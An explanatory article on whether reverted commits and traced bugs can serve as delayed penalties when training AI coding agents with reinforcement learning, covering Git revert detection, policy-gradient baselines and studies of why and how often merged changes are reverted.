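# Reverted commits and traced defects as delayed negative reward for coding agents

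## What happens to code after it is merged, and why train on it?

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a software project's files, run commands and submit changes for inclusion in the project. Developers train such agents mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer at once. In real projects, evidence of whether a change was good may also come weeks after it is merged, when someone removes it or a programmer traces a customer's bug report back to it. Whether such events can serve as a penalty in training depends on how software projects record changes and how a penalty affects a model.

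### From commit to deployment

Most projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. The glossary of Git, the most widely used program for this, defines a commit as a single point in that history, but in everyday use the word means the changes made since the previous point. Every commit has an author, a date, a message and a unique identifier, so anyone can find out who changed what and when. Commits form branches, which are parallel lines of development. One branch holds the version the project treats as current, and merging brings the contents of another branch into it.

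On GitHub, most changes reach the main branch through a pull request (PR), which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. People can discuss the changes there before they are merged. The author commits changes on a separate branch and opens the request. Automated checks then try to build the software and run its tests, while reviewers comment on individual lines. Once the change passes the required checks and reviews, somebody merges it. Human review is often missing when an agent writes the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

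Merged code does not affect anybody outside the project until the team deploys it, which means putting a version of the software into operation for its users (engineers say "into production"). Some teams deploy many times a day and others every few weeks. A fault in merged code can stay harmless until deployment, and often for much longer, until a user meets the conditions that trigger it.

When a fault appears, programmers usually either repair it with a bug-fixing commit, which leaves the rest of the earlier work in place, or revert the earlier commit entirely. According to the Git manual, the revert command records new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, "often only a faulty one". Both the reverted commit and the reverting commit stay in the history, so researchers can count reverts years later. The command also writes a standard message with the identifier of the commit it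 undoes. The manual strongly recommends that programmers explain why they are reverting a commit, but Git does not enforce this.

### What a negative reward does

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a coding agent, the situation is the task plus everything the agent has read so far, and the action is what it writes next. Many systems simplify this by treating a complete answer as one action.

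The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the basic update, known as the policy gradient, in a form equivalent to this:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's internal weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. The term $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and the expression with the $\nabla$ sign is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Because the step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number, the sign of $r - b$, the reward minus a baseline, determines whether the weights move in that direction or in the opposite one, which makes the action less likely.

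In the simplest case, the baseline is the average reward of all the outputs in one round of training, called a batch. Subtracting it makes the updates less erratic without changing their expected direction. It also means that training can reinforce an output merely because it wasn't penalized, which matters a good deal when penalties are delayed. If some outputs in a batch receive −1 and the rest receive 0, the average is below zero, so every output with a 0 is above the baseline and becomes more likely.

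*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a penalty redistributes probability among the tokens, or short pieces of text, that a language model could write next. A negative reward lowers the score of each token the model wrote and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already had. For example, three possible next tokens in a function might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model writes the first and the code change later earns a reward of −1, training raises the score of the second token three times as much as that of the third, whether or not either is correct. Because a negative reward carries no information about the right answer, it helps to the extent that the model already gave good alternatives some probability.

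The training update for a token shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in that token approaches certainty, so penalizing a faulty program does little damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary syntax. This matters because several common training methods apply the same value to every token of an answer. If one line in a 200-line change is wrong, the other 199 lines receive the same penalty.

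Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems using only penalties for its wrong answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. Training only on right answers reached 74.1%, and PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from both, reached 76.6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on penalties solved 96.9% of the problems, against 91.2% for the model trained only on right answers, because the penalties had kept its output varied.

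So a signal that consists only of penalties can work in principle, but the conditions were favorable. A program checked each answer immediately against a known solution, and the untrained model failed on more than a third of single attempts, so there were many mistakes to penalize. Penalties from events after a merge would arrive late and be much rarer, and some would be assigned to sound code.

### What tests and reviewers leave open

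Outcomes from real projects are useful for training because the checks before a merge don't catch everything. Tests can reject correct code as well as accept incorrect code. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives agents real problem reports from open-source projects and runs the projects' own tests on the proposed solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tests can be too strict, since they were written to validate one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes solutions that pass the tests but behave differently from the developers' own fix, some of them incorrectly. It also found that the benchmark skipped test files that the original fix had not modified, which inflated scores considerably.

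Code can pass its tests and still not deserve to be merged, because reviewers apply a broader standard. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, judge agent-written solutions that had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after a correction for noise in their decisions. The study covered 296 contributions and involved four maintainers from three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current agents in normal use.

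A merge decision is a richer signal than a test result, but it has limits. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 152,000 pieces of work that coding agents had done for real users, but could attach a merge outcome to only 6% of them. They also warn against equating a merge with success, because several conversations with an agent may contribute to one pull request, and a user may discard or repair the agent's changes before merging. Their finer measure, the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final merged version, addresses that problem but, like the merge decision, doesn't capture what happens to the code afterward.

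A change can pass every test, win a reviewer's approval and still break something a month later. At the time of the merge, the reviewer has only the code and the test results to go on, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A slow network, an unusual currency or the month-end billing run may not come up for weeks, and in the meantime other programmers may alter code the change depends on.

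Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often merged agent code is later repaired. They took 4,505 merged agent pull requests from popular open-source projects, almost all from the first seven months of 2025, and searched the 30 days after each merge for a later pull request that was classed as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether the later request repaired the specific change the earlier one had made. Such repairs followed 4.5% of the merges (about 4.1% after correcting for the language model's errors), half of them within the first week. The true share of faulty merges is probably higher, because the count leaves out defects that surfaced after day 30, were repaired in other files, or went unnoticed.

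A delayed penalty could reach these cases. The record already exists in the repository, and it includes failures that nobody had written a test for. However, the penalties would be sparse. At a rate of 4.5%, a batch of 1,000 merged changes would contain 45 penalties, and such sparse rewards make policy gradient updates noisier.

### One change with three possible histories

An online shop charges customers' cards through an outside payment provider. When the provider does not respond in time, a function in the shop's code sends the charge again. On day 0, a coding agent edits this payment-retry function so that it retries sooner. The tests pass, a reviewer approves the pull request, and the team merges it. The merged change can then have one of three outcomes.

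- **Version A.** On day 3 a programmer reverts the commit. A partner team has postponed the feature that needed the faster retries. The code itself is sound.
- **Version B.** The change stays in and goes into production. On day 55 a customer reports double charges. The provider had accepted the first charge but confirmed it late, and by then the function had already sent a second one. On day 60 a programmer merges a fix.
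- **Version C.** By day 60 there has been no revert, no complaint and no fix.

On day 0 the project's records look the same in all three versions. The most obvious penalty rule gives a change −1 if somebody has reverted it or traced a bug to it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three versions form one batch, with their average reward as the baseline $b$. The table gives the reward $r$ on two dates and, after the arrow, the value of $r - b$ that would enter the update.

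| Version | Is the code faulty? | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −1 → −0.67 | −1 → −0.33 |
| B | Yes | 0 → +0.33 | −1 → −0.33 |
| C | Unknown | 0 → +0.33 | 0 → +0.67 |

Training on day 30 would make version A's sound code less likely and version B's double-charging code more likely. Waiting another month would make B's reward negative, provided that somebody traces the bug to the right commit. A's sound code would still count as a failure, and C would get the largest positive reward, though nobody knows whether its code is sound.

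**Delay.** In version B the evidence appears 55 days after the merge and reaches the repository on day 60. Under a 30-day window, like the one in *Who Finishes the Job?*, the change would count as "no fix". Version C is harder still, because on day 60 the function may be correct, or the provider may not have been slow yet, in which case the wait may have barely begun. Other signals from real use come much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train the coding model of the editor Cursor on users' reactions, which arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. They can release a new version of the model every five hours, so 288 versions would fit between the merge and the fix in version B.

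**The penalty can fall on the wrong commit.** The fix on day 60 shows which lines had to change, but not which earlier commit made them wrong. The standard method for finding that commit, SZZ, looks up the one that last touched those lines. If a colleague had rearranged the function on day 20 without altering its behaviour, a simple version of SZZ could stop at the colleague's commit and leave the agent's without a penalty. Penalising every change whose files later needed a fix is cruder and does worse. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 1,032 merged agent changes were followed within 30 days by a fix to one of the same files, but only 203 of them by a fix for the change itself, so about four in five of those penalties would have been undeserved.

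**Reverts without a fault.** The revert in version A is unmistakable, arrives quickly and is easy to attribute, but it has nothing to do with the quality of the code. Programmers also remove sound code when schedules or designs change. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), a study of agent pull requests, does not use reverts as a main outcome because they can stem from redesign or other maintenance as well as from defects. Penalising the model for version A would teach it to avoid a correct edit because another team had changed its plans.

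## How is a revert detected, and how common are reverts?

A program can easily find a revert if the programmer used Git's revert command and kept the default message. Otherwise it has to rely on titles, file names or the code itself. Published revert rates for merged pull requests range from about 0.2% to 14.5%, partly because researchers use different detection rules.

### Searching for the hash

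If the agent's commit had the title "Retry payments sooner", the revert command would propose a message like this:

```
Revert "Retry payments sooner"

This reverts commit 8fa7f667cf61386257c00d6e954855cc3215ae91.
```

The 40 characters at the end are the commit's hash, the identifier that Git computes from its contents. Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits being Reverted?*, searched the histories of six projects for this message with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text:

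```
^Revert \".*This reverts commit ([0-9a-f]{40}).*
```

The message must begin with "Revert" and a quotation mark, and later contain the standard sentence with a 40-digit hash. The parentheses capture the hash, which can be used to look up the reverted commit, with its author and date.

A match is strong evidence because the message identifies the reverted commit. However, the pattern only works if the programmer keeps the standard text. When somebody runs *git revert* from a terminal, Git opens the message for editing, so they can rewrite or delete the sentence. Git later added a shorter form, such as "This reverts commit 8fa7f667 (do this and that, 2022-04-25)", so that programmers could use the title to explain why they were reverting. The pattern fails on these messages because the hash has only eight digits and the title may no longer start with "Revert". A Git setting can make the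 short form the default, so a count could miss a whole team's reverts.

Even when the pattern finds a hash, the training system may not have stored it. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one new commit with a new hash. A later revert cites the new hash, so a system that stored only the hashes from the agent's branch would find no match. Copying a commit to another branch also creates a new hash. If the project uses an ordinary merge commit, a revert of that commit cites one hash but undoes everything the branch brought in. A detector therefore needs a list linking each pull request to all the commits that came out of it.

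Developers can also revert the same commit more than once. Shimagaki and colleagues describe an Android commit that developers reverted because of crashes, then reverted again on the branch for the Lollipop release. Both reverts appeared in the history after the branches were merged. For the Lollipop period, they counted 970 reverting commits and 876 reverted ones, so counting reverting commits would overstate the number of reverted commits by about 11%. A training system should penalize a change once, even if developers reverted it on several branches.

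### Matching by title, number or file

On GitHub, a revert is often its own pull request. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) counted a pull request as reverted if, within 30 days of its merge, a later one in the same repository had "revert" in its title and referred to the original by title or number. This rule still works after squashing, because titles and numbers don't depend on commit hashes. It misses reverts committed directly to the main branch, and it can pick the wrong target when several pull requests share a title such as "Fix failing tests". As Hua describes it, the rule also doesn't require the later pull request to have been merged.

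*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a much looser rule. For each merged pull request, it retrieved the commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file during the next 90 days and flagged those with a revert-style message. The paper does not print the message pattern. As described, the rule does not require the revert to name the pull request or any of its commits, so a revert-style commit on the same file appears to be enough.

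Nobody has reverted version C of the payment-retry change. But suppose a colleague changes the currency formatting in the same file on day 35 and reverts that edit on day 40. The rule as described would count the agent's change as reverted, along with every other pull request from the previous 90 days whose most-changed file was this one. False flags of this kind are likely to be common in files that many people edit.

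A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of pull requests that somebody really reverted with a recognizable message, and $q$ the chance that an unrelated revert touches the same file within the window. If the two are independent, the rule flags a share

$$f = p + (1-p)\,q$$

Kraishan's figure for human pull requests, $f$ = 11.5%, is consistent with people having reverted 11.5% of them and no false flags, or with people having reverted 2% and $q$ being about 9.7%. In the second case, only about one in six flagged pull requests had really been reverted, and a reward based on the flag would wrongly penalize almost five pull requests for each one it penalized correctly.

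### Undoing that leaves no standard message

Programmers often undo a change by deleting the new lines by hand and committing the result under an ordinary title. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) describes a commit called "Preserve backward compatible ctor" and a later one called "Remove redundant ctor" ("ctor" is short for constructor, the code that sets up an object). The second commit may have removed what the first had kept, but confirming this would require reading the code.

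The same study contains a partial revert whose message begins "Reverted the part of the previous commit" and gives an explanation but no hash. The strict pattern would miss it, and a search for the word "revert" would count it as a full revert. A commit with the standard message may also be a partial revert, because a programmer can run the revert command, keep some of the original commit's lines and leave the message unchanged.

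A team can also remove a commit by rewriting the branch's history. This leaves no reverting commit, so a detector that reads only the current history misses the removal. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) detects such removals by comparing successive snapshots of a branch in Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, and looking for commits that are missing from the later snapshot.

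Some reverts can be detected from the code alone, even when the commit message doesn't mention them. Git hashes the contents of each file, so if a commit restores a file exactly to its state before the agent's change, the file gets its old hash back. This stops working if somebody else has edited the file in between, and the detector then has to compare individual lines. Repairs that keep most of the original change don't count as reverts, so a revert count would exclude most of the verified follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found at 1.62 times the human odds.

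Reverts of reverts cause the opposite problem, since they bring code back. Git used to title them `Revert "Revert "foo""`, which matches the strict pattern, so the first reverting commit would itself count as a reverted commit. Buddenhagen (2023), in *[PATCH v2] sequencer*, a message to Git's mailing list, proposed the title `Reapply "foo"` instead, and Git now uses it. A search for titles containing "revert" doesn't match the new titles, so it avoids that error but also misses the return of the original change.

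### Why the rates run from 0.2% to 14.5%

The two studies of agent-era pull requests give these figures:

| Study and group | Merged pull requests | Window | Share counted as reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, humans | about 3,000 | 90 days | 11.5% |
| Kraishan, OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 90 days | 6.1% |
| Kraishan, Devin | 2,185 | 90 days | 14.5% |
| Kraishan, GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 90 days | 12.5% |
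| Kraishan, Cursor | 946 | 90 days | 11.4% |
| Kraishan, Claude Code | 267 | 90 days | 10.5% |
| Hua, users of Claude Fable 5 | 5,878 | 30 days | 0.3% |
| Hua, developers about to switch models | 7,471 | 30 days | 0.2% |

The pull requests Kraishan studied come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' contributions. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, and all come from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Only Codex and Devin differed from the human group by more than chance would explain. Compared with the human group, the odds of a flag were half as high for Codex and 1.31 times as high for Devin.

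Kraishan describes the human group as a matched baseline from the same repositories, but the numbers in the revert comparison do not fit that description. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, which also contain 9,750 agent pull requests. The comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of those must come from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison. Projects differ in how many people edit each file and whether they use the revert command at all, so Codex's low figure may partly reflect the projects it was used in. Kraishan also acknowledges that users choose which tasks to give to which agent.

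Busier files do not seem to explain the differences between agents. The files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than those changed by humans, which should have produced more false flags. Copilot's files received the fewest later commits of any group, yet its flag rate was about the same as the human rate. These commit counts do not show how often the later commits were reverts of something else.

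The flags also don't match Kraishan's other measures of quality well. Across all five agents, 2.9% of the analyzed pull requests contained a security smell (a pattern that often goes with a vulnerability, such as a password written into the code), against 4.6% for humans. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its flag rate was no higher than the human rate. Its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for humans, so there was more code in which a smell could occur. Size also affects Kraishan's churn measure, which divides the number of later commits on the most-changed file by the number of lines in the original change. Claude Code had the lowest churn, probably in large part because its changes were the largest. Devin's churn was at the human level, although its flag rate was higher.

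Hua studied whether developers got more work merged when they had access to a stronger model, and checked reverts as a secondary measure. Among 5,878 merged pull requests by 297 developers from the early summer of 2026, 17 were followed by a matching revert, and the share was the same for the two models that most of these developers used. In a second sample of developers who changed to a newer model, Hua found 16 reverts among the 7,471 pull requests merged in the week before the switch and 2 among the 7,229 merged in the week after. Part of that drop occurred because some of the later pull requests had been observed for less than 30 days. Hua considers the counts too small to interpret on their own.

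The difference in observation window explains little of the gap between 11.5% and 0.3%. Tripling Hua's window would raise the 0.3% to about 0.9% if reverts arrived at a steady pace, and to less if most come early. The 11.5% human rate in Kraishan's data is still about thirteen times 0.9%.

The populations are very different. Authors merged their own work in 95% of the 2,019 pull requests that Hua examined in detail, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour, and around 70% of the developers' pull requests were in their own repositories. Someone who works alone and notices a mistake can correct it in the next commit, and has little reason to open a pull request with "revert" in the title. A formal revert is more useful in a popular project with many contributors, because it lets everyone else see what happened.

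Neither paper applies both rules to the same pull requests, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the rule and how much from the population. Using a strict rule, Shimagaki and colleagues found that developers had reverted 1% to 5% of commits in projects built mostly by large teams. That range lies between the two papers' rates, which is consistent with Hua's population lowering the rate and Kraishan's rule raising it. But they counted commits instead of pull requests, used no fixed window and studied code from a decade earlier. I would not rely on any one of these numbers alone, because 11.5% probably overstates how often people revert changes in popular projects, and 0.3% is weak evidence about projects with real review.

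### Reverts in the Linux kernel

The older study *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the revert rate depends on the kind of change when the project and detection rule stay the same. It examined three kinds of patches, or proposed changes, that had entered the Linux kernel by October 2016. The study searched commit messages for "revert" followed by a full or abbreviated commit hash, and excluded changes undone without such a message because the methods for detecting them were too error-prone.

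Developers later reverted 2.81% of the 4,417 patches that people wrote by hand in response to bug reports, 0.27% of the patches written after a warning from a bug-detection tool, and 0.32% of the 4,050 patches that a program generated from a template. The rate therefore varied about tenfold within one project. Some of the difference may be due to time, because the tool-supported patches were generally more recent and developers had less time to revert them.

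The median delay before a revert was 60 days for the handwritten patches, 250 days for those based on tool warnings and 20 days for the generated ones. The last two medians are based on very few cases, since the percentages imply only two reverted patches in the tool-warning group and about 13 in the generated group. The 60-day median is more reliable because it is based on roughly 124 reverts. A 30-day window would have missed more than half of the reverts of handwritten patches but fewer than half of the reverts of generated ones, so a short window can distort a comparison as well as lower the totals.

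### What to record for a reward

A yes or no for each change may be enough to count reverts, but assigning a penalty requires more detail, starting with the exact commit that was reverted and the pull request that commit came from. If the only evidence is a revert-style message on a commit to the same file, the detector should record the case as unresolved and leave the reward unchanged.

It should also measure how much of the change disappeared. One simple measure is

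$$u = \frac{\text{added lines later removed} + \text{removed lines later restored}}{\text{lines added} + \text{lines removed}}$$

If the payment-retry change added 30 lines and removed 10, and a later commit removes 8 of the new lines and restores 2 of the old ones, then $u$ is 10/40, or 0.25. Giving this change the same penalty as a complete revert would also punish the other 30 line edits, which the project kept.

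Git stores both the date when the author wrote a commit and the date when somebody applied it. In the Linux data, these were a median of two to four days apart, depending on the kind of patch. For a reward, the relevant interval runs from when the change reached the main branch to when the revert did. The record should also include the date of the detector's last check, because "no revert" only covers the period up to that date.

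Who made the revert affects how much weight it deserves. In Linux, the author of a revert must explain why it is needed and submit it to the same review as any other patch, so Koyuncu and colleagues consider such reverts probably well justified. A revert that one person merges into their own repository a few minutes later has not been checked this way. The detector should therefore store which account made the revert, whether that account belongs to a person or an agent, and whether anyone else approved the revert.

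Finally, a reverted change may be restored later. One developer's comment in the data of Shimagaki and colleagues reads "I think we can re-land this change". A "Reapply" commit gives the hash of the reverting commit, not the original, so a detector has to follow the chain of hashes. It also has to look for the same lines in new commits, because merging a branch again after somebody reverts its merge commit does not restore the old changes, and programmers may submit them as new commits instead.

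Suppose that in version A the partner team resumes its feature on day 75 and a programmer reapplies the agent's edit unchanged. That is good evidence that the revert on day 3 was not due to a fault in the code, so the training system should withdraw the penalty. If the programmer had corrected something first, the difference between the original and corrected edits would show which lines the penalty should have applied to.

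## Why are commits reverted, and how many reverts mean bad code?

A perfect revert detector would show only that somebody undid a change. Whether the agent deserves a penalty depends on the reason, which comparisons of coding agents sometimes ignore. *rise of the overnight agents*, a 2026 blog post from Greptile, which sells automated code review, starts from the rule of thumb that a reverted pull request was probably a poor one.

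The most detailed evidence on this rule predates coding agents. Shimagaki and colleagues, whose search pattern for reverts appears above, tried to find out why developers reverted each commit and succeeded for 1,473 reverting commits, 47% of those they found.

### How the reasons were established

Two of the six projects, X and Y, belonged to Sony Mobile, which built its phone software on code from Google and the chip maker Qualcomm. Two others covered the development of Android Lollipop and Marshmallow. The last two were Gerrit, a code review tool, and git-repo, a small program for managing many repositories at once.

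| Project | Commits | Share reverted | Median days to revert | Middle half of delays (days) | Reverting commits with a known reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony X | 17,537 | 2.9% | 35 | 9–91 | 406 of 513 |
| Sony Y | 10,674 | 5.1% | 24 | 10–55 | 414 of 544 |
| Android Lollipop | 75,452 | 1.2% | 1 | 0–5 | 266 of 970 |
| Android Marshmallow | 67,445 | 1.5% | 2 | 0–8 | 338 of 1,038 |
| Gerrit | 7,151 | 0.6% | 8 | 2–103 | 42 of 42 |
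| git-repo | 677 | 1.0% | 12 | 2–62 | 7 of 7 |

The classification took four rounds. In the first, the lead author, who had worked on project X, read the messages of all its reverting commits. He started with four reasons from an earlier study of rejected patches and added eight of his own. In the second, the team applied the list to the other projects and split categories that were too broad, including bugs. Most bugs led to a revert within a few days, but some only after months. The delay depended mainly on who had found the bug, so the team made bugs reported by users and other teams a separate reason.

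In the third round, the team randomly picked 30 of the 91 developers involved in project Y's reverts and asked them for the background to particular commits. Twenty replied, covering 81 reverting commits, and their explanations matched the team's reading in 71 cases. The other ten answers led the team to divide "requirement change" into features that nobody needed any more and solutions that had become obsolete. Neither points to a fault in the code, so these corrections probably didn't affect the distinction that matters for a reward. However, the survey covered only one project, and the researchers had inside knowledge of Sony's work.

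In the last round, the team read the code review discussions and found reasons for another 124 Android reverts and nine at Sony. About 70% of the Android reverts still remained unexplained. One Android developer commented, "I can't remember what the original reason for the revert was".

The final list has 13 reasons. Six are internal and involve the author, the reviewers or others working directly on the change. Seven are external and involve other teams, customers or code from outside. Among reverts with a known reason, external reasons accounted for 80% in Sony X and 86% in Sony Y, while internal reasons accounted for 71% in Android Lollipop and 72% in Android Marshmallow. Internal reasons were also more common in Gerrit and git-repo.

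Sony's dependence on other companies explains much of the contrast. When Google or Qualcomm updated their code, Sony's developers often had to redesign their own. A requirements analyst also said that when a vendor's module crashed, Sony's programmers wrote a temporary workaround to keep the feature running, then reverted it once the vendor delivered a repair. Workarounds for problems in outside components accounted for 17% to 31% of Sony's reverted commits. Such reverts are planned, so an agent penalized for them would learn to avoid writing workarounds, including those that keep a product usable for the six weeks it takes the vendor to respond.

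### Whether the author could have done better

The internal and external groups only roughly separate bad code from good. One revert with the comment "The original fix seems to have led to boot failures in QA" is in an external category because other people found the failure. Entering the wrong bug number counts as internal, although Shimagaki and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes hardly affect the software's behavior.

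For training, a more useful question is whether the author could have done better with the information available when writing the change. The table regroups the 13 reasons by the answer. The last column gives the lowest and highest median delay among the Sony and Android projects.

| Reason for the revert | Group in the study | Could the author have done better? | Median days to revert |
|---|---|---|---|
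| Compilation error | Internal | Yes | 0–2 |
| Incomplete fix | Internal | Yes | 1–12 |
| Bug found by tests or close colleagues | Internal | Yes | 1–6 |
| Wrong approach to the problem | Internal | Yes | 3–11 |
| Bug reported by users or other teams | External | Yes | 22–83 |
| Delivery slip, such as a wrong bug number | Internal | Doubtful | 0–2 |
| Obsolete solution | External | Doubtful | 28–82 |
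| Conflict with outside code | External | Doubtful | 29–117 |
| Investigation or debugging | External | Doubtful | 7–26 |
| Move to another branch | Internal | No | 1–17 |
| Temporary workaround | External | No | 6–43 |
| Feature no longer needed | External | No | 1–50 |
| Refactoring (restructuring of code) | External | No | 56–90 |

A delivery slip is a real mistake, but not one in the code. For example, if an agent cites the wrong bug number, the penalty should apply to the text of the commit message and not to the edit.

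Solutions usually became obsolete because outside components were updated in incompatible ways, which caused 89% of these reverts in Sony's project X and 78% in project Y. But one revert in this category has the comment "We've committed a better fix", which suggests that the first fix could have been better. Conflicts with outside code mostly occurred when Sony imported a feature that clashed with one of its own. The imported feature's author could not have seen Sony's private code, but an agent with access to both codebases might have noticed the clash. Reverts for investigation include removals of debugging output that developers never meant to keep, and reverts made "while we investigate", some of which may lead developers to find a fault.

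Penalizing only early reverts would avoid many undeserved penalties at Sony. Problems that the commit author's colleagues or tests found led to reverts within days, while many harmless reasons led to reverts only after a month or more. But this rule would miss bugs that had reached users, whose median delay before a revert was at least 22 days in every project where the study gives one. It would also penalize some sound code, because unneeded features in the Lollipop data were reverted after a median of one day, the same as bugs found internally.

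### How many penalties would fall on sound code?

Assume that an agent loses one point for every revert and, as a first approximation, that internal reasons indicate faulty code and external ones don't. In Sony's two projects, 682 of the 820 reverts with a known reason were external, so 83% of the lost points would be for sound code. In Android, the published percentages imply about 172 external reverts out of 604, or 28%.

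These figures leave out the unexplained reverts, and nothing guarantees that those had the same mix of reasons. The possible range is easy to calculate. If a project has $n$ reverts, of which $c$ have a known reason and $h$ of those are harmless, the true harmless share $H$ must satisfy

$$\frac{h}{n} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \frac{h + (n-c)}{n}$$

The lower limit assumes that every unexplained revert removed faulty code, and the upper limit that every one removed sound code.

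| Project | Harmless share, known reasons only | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony X | 80% | 64% | 84% |
| Sony Y | 86% | 65% | 89% |
| Android Lollipop | 29% | 8% | 81% |
| Android Marshmallow | 28% | 9% | 77% |

If every revert were penalized, most of the penalties for Sony would be undeserved on this classification, whatever the reasons for the unexplained reverts. For Android, the share of deserved penalties could be anywhere from a quarter to nine in ten, depending on those reasons.

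The delays make the upper limit for Android look too pessimistic. Three-quarters of all Lollipop reverts came within five days. For every external reason except unneeded features, at least half of the explained reverts took longer than that. If the unexplained reverts had similar delays, those six external reasons together could account for at most half of all Lollipop reverts. This argument doesn't apply to unneeded features and delivery slips, because developers reverted them quickly too.

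Regrouping the reasons changes Sony's figure only modestly. In project X, the second round moved 15 reverts from internal bugs to user reports. Adding them to the 80 internal reverts gives 95 possible faults, which lowers the harmless share of explained reverts from 80% to 77%. Leaving delivery slips and branch moves out of the possible faults raises it again. Shimagaki and colleagues chart the counts per reason without giving exact numbers, but they rank bugs first among Sony's internal reasons and delivery slips second, so slips and branch moves can't make up more than two-thirds of the 80. The harmless share is therefore between 77% and 90%, if all the doubtful external reasons count as harmless.

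In a company that builds on other firms' fast-moving code, roughly one revert in five indicates that the author could have done better. In a project like Android, which does most of its development in-house, a reasonable guess is two in three, but the evidence for that is much weaker. A reward that penalizes reverts could therefore be mostly correct in a project like Android and mostly wrong in a company that depends on other firms' code.

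### What later studies add

Yan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits*, collected 3,171 reverted commits from ten open-source Java projects. An automated tool that used a variant of SZZ had flagged 1,223 of them, or 39%, as bug-introducing. The share ranged from 16% in Hive, a data warehouse program, to 55% in the Java tools of the Eclipse programming environment. The researchers did not classify the reasons for the reverts.

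The numbers support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that predicting reverts and predicting bugs are separate problems, but 39% is a poor estimate of the share of reverts that removed faulty code. The tool identifies bug fixes largely from their commit messages, so it can miss a faulty commit that somebody reverted without explanation. It can also flag a sound commit if a later fix happened to change the same lines. In Gerrit, which both studies examined, the tool flagged 47% of reverted commits, whereas Shimagaki and colleagues attributed most reverts to internal reasons, especially bugs. Part of that gap may come from the samples. Yan and colleagues also counted a commit as reverted if a later one exactly reversed its edits to a single file, and they found 285 reverted commits in Gerrit, compared with 41 in the earlier study.

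The closest equivalent for agents is *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (2026), in which Oukay, Begoug and colleagues read 500 reverting commits from agents' pull requests and sorted them into eight categories. The largest was unintended side effects and overengineering, at 22.3%, followed by incorrect behaviour at 22.1%, poor code quality at 17.7% and dependency management at 12.5%. The first three add up to 62%, and an author could usually have avoided them. That share is close to the guess for Android and far above the figure for Sony.

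The 62% doesn't apply directly to merged changes, though, because Oukay and colleagues looked for reverting commits inside agents' pull requests. They found at least one such commit in 2.66% of the pull requests. Some of those commits may have undone the agent's work during review, before it was merged. A reviewer who asks for an unnecessary abstraction to be removed is responding to the code itself, and a business plan is much less likely to change in the few hours or days that a pull request is open. The sample therefore probably contains more author mistakes than a sample of reverts made after merging would.

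Their categories also show that "bad code" covers more than bugs. If an agent rewrites three working functions to fix a fourth, the program may pass every test, but a maintainer may still revert the change because it is too large to look after. A penalty would be fair there even though no user saw a failure, but a reward limited to confirmed defects would not include one.

### Can the stated reason correct the penalty?

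Penalizing the agent only when the reverting commit's message describes a fault works if there is a message to read. But only 138 of Sony's 1,057 reverting commits had a known internal reason, as did about 432 of Android's 2,008. Keeping only these would produce about five penalties per 1,000 commits at Sony and three in Android, some of them still for delivery mistakes. Most of the remaining Android reverts would provide no usable signal, although many probably removed faulty code.

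Leaving unexplained reverts out of the training batch is safer than giving them a reward of 0, because a reward of 0 can still reinforce a change.

Reasons are still often missing when agents write the code, at least for decisions made before a merge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests. It attributed 35.7% to failures in the agent's work and 31.2% to causes such as duplication, inactivity or superseded work, but found too little evidence to classify the other 33.1%. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample had no clear feedback explaining the rejection.

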